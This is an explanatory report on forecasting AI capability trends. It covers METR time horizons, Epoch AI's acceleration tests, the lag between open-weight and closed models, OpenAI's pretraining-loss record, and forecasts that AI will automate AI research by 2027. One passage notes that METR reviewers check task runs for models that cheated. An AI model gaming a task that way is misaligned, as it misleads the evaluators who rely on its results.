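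Ordinary assumptions can produce hyperbolic growth, in which the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling of some ability takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Forecasters use such curves for progress that speeds up further progress, as might happen if AI systems speed up AI research. Since no score can become infinite, they expect some physical limit to slow the growth before that date.

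The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used to plot it. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every few months, the trend is an exponential curve when plotted in hours and a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Disagreements about whether AI progress "is exponential" are therefore partly about which scale to use.

### Testing a curve on data left out of the fit

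A curve with more adjustable parameters can always fit past data more closely. With thirteen data points, a polynomial with thirteen coefficients passes through every one but usually gives absurd values beyond them. Cross-validation guards against this by hiding part of the data, fitting each curve to the rest and measuring how well it predicts the hidden part.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to eight curves, the five above and three of intermediate steepness. It used an expanding window, so each forecast relied only on earlier data. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. The researchers fitted every curve to the models released by then, predicted the scores of later ones and recorded the errors. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, until the data ran out. The main measure was the typical error over the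 six months after each window closed, with large errors counting for more than small ones.

The study covered four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. On the first three, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across those three measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

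That result held up under several checks. Counting only record-setters can distort a trend, because a lucky score stands as the record until a later model beats it. Frequent releases can also look like fast progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with daily values of the best available score, and reached the same broad conclusions. When it dropped individual models, however, a different curve often performed best. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. That uncertainty matters little for a forecast of the next six months, for which the curves give nearly the same results, but it matters a great deal for one that runs to 2029.

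Giving reasoning models their own line also relies on hindsight, because in June 2024 nobody outside a few companies knew they were a new kind of model. Epoch AI adds that the division isn't clear-cut, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer at about the same time.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers.

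Epoch AI had also looked for a single date at which the pace changed. It put the break in the ECI trend in April 2024, with progress 90% faster afterward, and the break in METR's trend in October 2024, with progress 40% faster. The April date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but a fitted break date is poor evidence about what caused the break. If a fitted line may bend but not jump, a sudden jump in the data pulls the bend to an earlier date. In the worked example, the lines through the first five and last eight models meet in December 2023, nine months before o1-mini existed.

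### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how the group estimates a time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the recorded length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. A model then attempts each task six times with suitable tools, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

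p = σ(β × (log H − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β (beta) sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. GPT-5's success also varied by task, rather than being a 50% chance on every two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR pays to do the tasks are new to each one, so an employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner.

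METR extends the trend with an exponential curve, which fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the level at which the curve is predicted to flatten.

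The estimated doubling time has fallen repeatedly. METR's original figure was seven months. Its first report also raised the possibility of a doubling every three to five months since 2024, though from only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). The most recent figure comes from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports it as roughly 3.6 months and says GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

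| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, all models since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The ECI implies a similar rate. It is rising 14 points a year, and about five points correspond to a doubling of the horizon, so the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

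METR's time horizons are much less certain than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28–47%. An error that stretches all task lengths by the same factor raises the trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, for example, those tasks are longer than estimated and the true doubling time is shorter. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

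The measurements are weakest for long tasks. In January, METR had measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Faisal reports that the November update added longer tasks, but that most of their lengths are again estimates.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a different set of tasks and finds a similar rate of growth, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. But it estimates a much higher level for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 38 hours against METR's estimate of about 12.

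An exponential forecast also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons within the 2-to-30-minute range probably required little improvement in the models. The leading models are now far beyond that range, so this can't explain their recent doublings.

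People who extended the older trend have mostly underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes predicting the best horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours, but the forecaster chose 24 in case progress had sped up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, and the forecaster conceded that the prediction was too low. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached a working week, which is at the edge of the forecaster's range if it means 40 hours.

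A different criticism is that the benchmark trend doesn't carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons based on employee use were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

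A constant 33-fold difference would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate, without overturning it. Naam's more damaging claim is that the difference is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. That comparison covers only four months, and employees probably give a model harder tasks as it improves. Still, METR's new tests suggest that models lag on work requiring judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough, according to Faisal.

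### A possible second acceleration

The trend may have broken again since reasoning models appeared. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined scores for Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the ECI. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

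Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published scores can be read in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several times, using only public models, only the Opus series, or the largest model family at each date. dprkay prefers to read the data as a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay concedes that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone, but says it doesn't rule out a jump with a smaller change of pace.

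Comparisons with followers depend on whether Anthropic's gain is treated as a one-off jump or a permanently faster pace. A one-off jump extends its lead by a fixed number of points, so a follower with a steeper trend could still catch up. If Anthropic's pace is permanently faster, its rivals also need to speed up to keep the gap from growing.

### Projecting when the follower overtakes

To forecast when a follower will overtake a leader, a forecaster fits a trend to each and finds where the two meet. The figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) imply a surprisingly early date for open-weight models to overtake closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, fitted trends to METR's time horizons in September. It found that open-weight models lagged by 4.4 months but that their time horizon doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

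At the closed models' pace, a lag of 4.4 months is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings. Closed models can therefore do tasks 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as long, which is the ratio Mozilla gives. Each month, open-weight models gain 1/3.9 = 0.256 doublings and closed models gain 1/5.5 = 0.182, so the gap shrinks by 0.075. It reaches zero after 0.8 / 0.075 = 10.7 months, in late July 2027 if one counts from the start of September. More generally, if L is the lag and d_o and d_c are the doubling times of open-weight and closed models, the wait is

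T = L × d_o / (d_c − d_o)

The denominator is the difference between two uncertain numbers, here only 1.6 months. Small changes in either doubling time thus have huge effects on the date, even if the lag stays at 4.4 months:

| Closed doubling time | Open-weight doubling time | Months until the lines cross |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3.9 months | 10.7 |
| 5.5 months | 4.5 months | 20 |
| 4.3 months | 3.9 months | 43 |
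| 3.9 months | 3.9 months | Never |
| 3.6 months | 3.9 months | Never, and the gap widens |

The 4.3 and 3.6 months in the closed column are METR's estimates for the frontier, which has consisted of closed models. Using 4.3 months moves the crossing from 2027 to 2030, and using 3.6 months eliminates it. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and the open-weight part is based on few models. Up to May 2026, the only open-weight models named in METR's list of additions were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, which was the last added, in November 2025.

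Mozilla's trend lines, extended backward, would have been 1.7 doublings apart a year earlier, implying a lag of more than nine months that has since halved. Lags on the ECI have not narrowed in this way since mid-2025. The 2027 crossing is best treated as an illustration of what would follow if both doubling times were right and both lasted.

scaling01 obtained two opposite answers in a single article in July 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the fitted curves had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, though the closing notes of the article say early 2027. On the ECI, the fitted lines never crossed. Both used models released by the same companies over roughly the same period.

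The Artificial Analysis index cannot go above 100, so scaling01 fitted it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens toward the ceiling. The ECI has no ceiling, and scaling01 fitted it with straight lines. Near a ceiling, the gap in points between leader and follower shrinks even when both improve equally. If the leader scores 90 and the follower 80, and both then improve enough to multiply their odds of success by e (about 2.7), they will score about 96.1 and 91.6. The gap falls from ten points to four and a half, although the ratio of their odds hasn't changed. Anyone who extended the trend in the point gap would wrongly predict that the follower will overtake the leader.

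But a ceiling alone cannot make one sigmoid cross another. The logit transformation, which takes the logarithm of the odds, turns both curves into straight lines, and the follower's line meets the leader's in the future only if it is steeper. scaling01 applied the transformation and found that the fastest Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, still improved faster. The index's top scores were also near the middle of the scale, where a sigmoid is almost straight. So the content of the index probably explains more of the conflict than its ceiling does. Chinese companies really had been improving faster at the short coding and agent tasks that make up more than half of the index.

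The 2027 date also calls for caution because the index changes. Mozilla's September ranking used version 4.1.1, while the Artificial Analysis page listing Kimi K3.1 Pro uses version 4.3.2. A crossing that was forecast in July may therefore refer to a scale that nobody uses by 2027.

The individual slopes are fragile on either index because they rest on few data points. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic has been gaining 25 ECI points a year, the steepest rate of any company, but only 18.1 without Mythos Preview, whose ECI score is itself converted from Anthropic's version of the index. Z.ai gains 16.2 points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. These slopes are so close that one strong or weak release can change the forecast from a crossing in a few years to no crossing at all.

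The choice of models also affects the forecast. Using a whole country's record-setters avoids the bias of looking only at its fastest companies, but it can give inconsistent results. The Chinese trend line reaches the level of Mythos Preview about ten weeks later than Moonshot's own line does, even though a country reaches a level as soon as one of its companies does. This is probably because the national line also includes older models from slower companies.

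### How the Mythos Preview forecast is faring

A forecast that a follower will overtake the leader depends on both of their trends continuing. A forecast of when the follower will match a specific past model is more reliable, because that model's score is fixed. For example, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models in general would match Mythos Preview, which has an ECI of 161, in March 2027, and made separate forecasts for Moonshot and Z.ai.

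| Trend used | Central date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's models | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai's models | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| All Chinese record-setters | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

By early December 2026, none of the forecasts' central dates had arrived, but Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. If that model scored 161 or more on the ECI, the forecasts were too cautious. Moonshot's own trend line stood at about 159 that day, so a typical Moonshot model would have fallen about two points short.

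Artificial Analysis's Progress Index allows an indirect comparison between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, and therefore ahead of the earlier Fable 5. scaling01 puts Fable 5 at 160 on the ECI, one point below Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, may already have matched Mythos Preview or come very close. That would mean catching up took 6.5 months from Mythos Preview's launch in April. scaling01's central estimates were between 8.5 and 11 months, and the lower end of the widest interval was 6.6 months.

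However, Kimi K3's lag was three to four months shorter on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index than on the ECI, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have some of the same advantage on the Progress Index. If so, it would score below Fable 5 on the ECI, near the 159 that the trend predicted. The forecasts based on the two companies' own trends would then look about right, but the March date for China as a whole would still look late, because a Moonshot model at 159 in October would need only two more points. Nathan Lambert judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview in cyber capabilities by the end of October, which also favours the earlier dates, though only for one skill.

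## What a narrowing gap says about when advanced AI will arrive

A narrowing gap is evidence about when advanced AI will arrive only if it is more likely under some arrival dates than others. If followers would probably have gained on leaders whether advanced AI was three years away or thirty, their gains should not change a timeline. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. If the ratio is close to one, the observation barely favors either hypothesis.

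It is also not certain that the gap is narrowing. On the ECI, the lag between open-weight and closed models has had no clear trend since mid-2025, so the arguments below apply mainly to the tests and indexes where followers have gained on the leaders.

### Arguments from the gap to a date

The same narrowing can support opposite conclusions, depending on what caused it. Each argument also needs a further premise, which people often leave out.

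| Supposed cause of the narrowing | Further premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's progress has slowed | The slowdown will last | Advanced AI arrives later |
| Progress has become cheap to repeat | The leader can use the same savings to go further | Advanced AI arrives sooner |
| Progress has become cheap to repeat | The savings only help with what someone has already done | The date stays the same, but more developers get there soon afterward |
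| The leader is keeping its best models back | Followers are not hiding equally good ones | The public gap says little, and arrival may be nearer than public models suggest |
| The tests have become too easy, or followers train for them | Better tests would still separate the models | The gap says little |

In August 2024, open-weight models had almost caught up with the leading models because the leaders were improving slowly. The slowdown ended the following month, when reasoning models arrived, so anyone who had argued from the narrow gap that AI was stalling would have been wrong to expect the slowdown to last.

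The argument from cheap progress has some striking support. In September 2026 the small AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the model as it stands after pretraining, the main training run) with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run and beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. Magic estimates from its own scaling curves that others would have needed more than $100 million to match that result.

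A base model that predicts text well may still do useful work poorly, and it needs much more training before it can compete with a finished model. If the saving is real, though, it could affect arrival dates in either of the ways in the table. Many more companies could afford to reproduce the models of 2026. A leader that found or copied the method could also apply it to a training run a hundred times larger, which would make advanced AI arrive sooner. The gap would narrow in the first case and might widen in the second, so its size is a poor guide to which is happening.

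### A worked update

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive "early" (by the end of 2030) and then learns that the measured gap has narrowed. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| State of the world | Chance if AI arrives early | Chance if AI arrives late | Chance that the gap narrows in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader is slowing | 10% | 30% | 70% |
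| Progress has become cheap to repeat | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Models withheld or tests saturated | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| None of these | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Multiplying each chance by its value in the last column and adding the results gives the probability of a narrowing gap, which is 61% if advanced AI arrives early and 60% if it arrives late. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.02, which raises the probability of early arrival from 50% to 50.4%.

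Using different numbers changes this result only a little. The chance of a slowing leader might be 5% if advanced AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late. If the remaining rows are 30%, 30% and 35% for early arrival and 15%, 15% and 20% for late arrival, the starting 50% chance of early arrival falls only to 48%. The update is small because the gap could narrow for several reasons, which point to different arrival dates.

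Knowing why the gap narrowed would be much more useful. With the numbers in the table, learning that the leader really was slowing would cut the 50% to 25%, and learning that progress had become cheap would raise it to 60%. In reality, several causes can operate at once, which would complicate the update but not obviously make it larger.

### Evidence about the cause

The leaders' scores are not rising more slowly than before. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) reports more recent figures. Among reasoning models, the open-weight frontier has gained 13.3 ECI points a year, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 for the frontier as a whole, obtained by the same method. At those rates the gap grows by about 3 points a year. With Epoch AI's lower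 estimate of 14, it would stay nearly constant. Neither comparison fits the idea that followers are catching up with leaders who have stalled.

Held-out tests help to separate real catching up from practice on familiar questions. If followers had become better at everything, they would gain on private tests too. But on CAISI's private software test, the best open-weight model of June 2026 did no better than the best of April, so at least some of the narrowing elsewhere probably comes from the tests themselves. Leaders also outgrow tests, and a test on which the leader scores near the maximum understates its lead over everyone else. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update for METR includes a warning that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

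There is less evidence about unreleased models. METR's report on Anthropic includes a chart of several, scored on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. METR's recent trend line for Anthropic rises by about 29 points a year, so the difference amounts to roughly three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks each pair are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the comparison is little evidence about larger models that Anthropic might be holding back. Three and a half months passed between the internal version of Mythos Preview and the first comparable public model, which suggests that the hidden lead is sometimes much longer.

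This evidence weighs against the explanation that the leader is slowing down. It gives some support both to the explanation that progress takes few resources and to the explanation that the tests are imperfect. Only the comparison on private tests required measuring the gap.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures are a direct record of how fast one leading developer had been progressing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use pretraining loss to set shared limits on the pace of AI development. He acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

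OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed set of unseen text from its own codebase. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to the correct token, so a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them to probabilities.

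| Loss | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects | 50–51% |

METR calculated how quickly the loss had been falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range would take five or six months at the newer pace and about three years at the older one. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

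The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference among open-weight models.

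Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet AI progressed rapidly in those years, mostly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone who saw the flat loss curve in 2025, and a follower only a few months behind, could have argued persuasively that AI was stalling when it was in fact improving rapidly.

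For the same reason, a steep fall in loss need not mean an equally steep rise in capability. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index changed pace when the loss did. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggested as a possible explanation that models also differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on an answer. Progress in that skill can raise scores while the loss stays flat, and slower progress could hide the benefit of better pretraining.

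OpenAI might simply have been repairing a weakness. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied all the improvements it had saved up, and then used computing power it already had. That would produce a sudden, steep fall that ends when the backlog runs out. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, which seems fair.

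*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, offers a partial check by giving Anthropic's loss curve. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had not been flat before. This is roughly what gw's account predicts, since a company with no backlog would have less to catch up on. The two companies used different text, so their loss levels are not comparable.

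The loss record is strong evidence that pretraining has not stopped working, as Raschka emphasises in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). It is weaker evidence of a lasting sevenfold acceleration. Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI achieved the improvement through bigger training runs or better methods. Of the two, only better methods would be cheap for a follower to copy.

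### Why the AI Futures Project shortened its forecast

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. For much of 2026, the group thought that real progress was slower than the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and the group later raised this to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added two new ways of estimating that date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, but the forecasts hardly changed.

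The forecasts changed sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

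They name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They found that progress on AECI since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues combined these findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Even in the group's most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

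The group then used several methods to turn this into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the amount of research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
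| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

The methods listed in the update all concern how fast the leading companies are moving and how much of their research AI is doing, and none uses the gap between leaders and followers. The group discusses followers when it considers the consequences, because it thinks China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system and perhaps the weights. The most prominent shortening of timelines in 2026 therefore owed little or nothing to the narrowing gap.

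Several of the methods depend on data from one company, so their close agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from checking most of the key evidence, and METR considered much of that evidence open to more than one interpretation. When models from all developers are included, METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times. If AI were responsible for 80% of that smaller increase, the speed-up would be about 1.3 times instead of 1.7.

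nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that dates from 2024. In response to METR's report, nostalgebraist separated the ECI frontier by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and this sped up the whole frontier. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI to become the frontier. On this view each company sped up once, so the second acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with the first acceleration, because they weren't good enough at the time.

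METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. If that explanation is correct, Anthropic's faster pace is much weaker evidence about 2027 than Lifland and colleagues concluded, because the gain from reinforcement learning would not necessarily compound.

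### Google DeepMind's contrary report

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had looked for the same effect in its own work and seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

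Naam tested the forecasts directly against Google's and OpenAI's figures on their employees' use of AI. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied that, at an 80% success rate, models would manage tasks more than 110 times as long as those they were completing inside either company. A difference that large is hard to dismiss, even though we should expect some difference because ordinary work is messier than a benchmark.

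DeepMind's report and METR's can both be true, because they concern different companies. Anthropic may have better models for research, or have found better ways to use them. DeepMind's position has also become less clear. On 29 November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. This was a remark in an interview, while the October report contained measurements, so the report probably deserves more weight for the period it covers. The report is still a reason to doubt that writing most of a company's code with AI automatically speeds up its progress.

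### Why a short lag might not last

If AI speeds up AI research, the companies with the best models and the most chips will benefit first and may pull away. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its Anthropic report, has worked out how large the effect on researchers would have to be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If AI doubles the growth of effective compute while the supply of chips grows no faster, methods must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, which follows if methods normally provide between two-thirds and half of the growth. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra then uses a range of 2 to 3.

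Improving the methods takes both research labour, L, and compute for experiments, K. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(L × K)

If K grows only as before, L must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. New improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that the labour now needed is perhaps ten times what people alone would provide, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the earlier pace. The acceleration could compound if better models speed up research further and that research produces still better models.

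Applying the same formula to two companies gives one possible reason a follower might fall behind. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but just as many researchers of equal skill. While people do the research, the follower's methods improve √(1 × 0.1) = 0.32 times as fast as the leader's. Once AI does almost all of the research, labour also depends on compute, because every copy of a model needs chips to run. The follower then has a tenth of the leader's labour too, and its methods improve only √(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1 times as fast. This extension of Cotra's model leaves out followers' copying from leaders, which has so far helped them a great deal. It also assumes that both companies' models are equally good at research, which favours the follower.

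Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion without the formula, arguing in April that automated research could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. It thought the compute gap had not changed much so far, which would explain the steady lag. But American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale, and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening.

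The lag in months could be slow to show such a change. Suppose the leader is 8 ECI points ahead and both sides gain 14 points a year, so the lag is about seven months. The leader's pace then doubles to 28 points a year, while the follower's stays the same. A year later the gap has nearly tripled, to 22 points, but the lag has grown only to about nine and a half months, because the leader gained its recent points so quickly. At 14 points a year, the follower would need about 19 months to reach the leader's current level.

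Followers might speed up too. They can also use AI for research, including open-weight models only a few months behind the best, and they might steal what they cannot build. If the follower in the example also doubled its pace after a year, the gap would stop growing at 22 points and the lag would stay at nine and a half months. A single speed-up that reaches the leader first therefore produces a larger but stable lead. To keep pulling away, the leader would have to keep accelerating faster than the follower.

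## What a narrowing gap says about risk

People who find a narrow gap alarming usually fear misuse, a careless race between developers, or governments losing control over who has powerful AI. These fears concern different gaps, since misuse depends on how soon open-weight models match closed ones, while racing depends on how close the nearest rival is to the leading developer. A narrow gap can also be good, because it makes it harder for one company or country to dominate the others.

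### The preparation window

AISI treats the gap between open-weight and closed models as time to prepare, because nobody can police the use of an open-weight model. Until open-weight models catch up, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. After that, attackers can have the same abilities without the safeguards.

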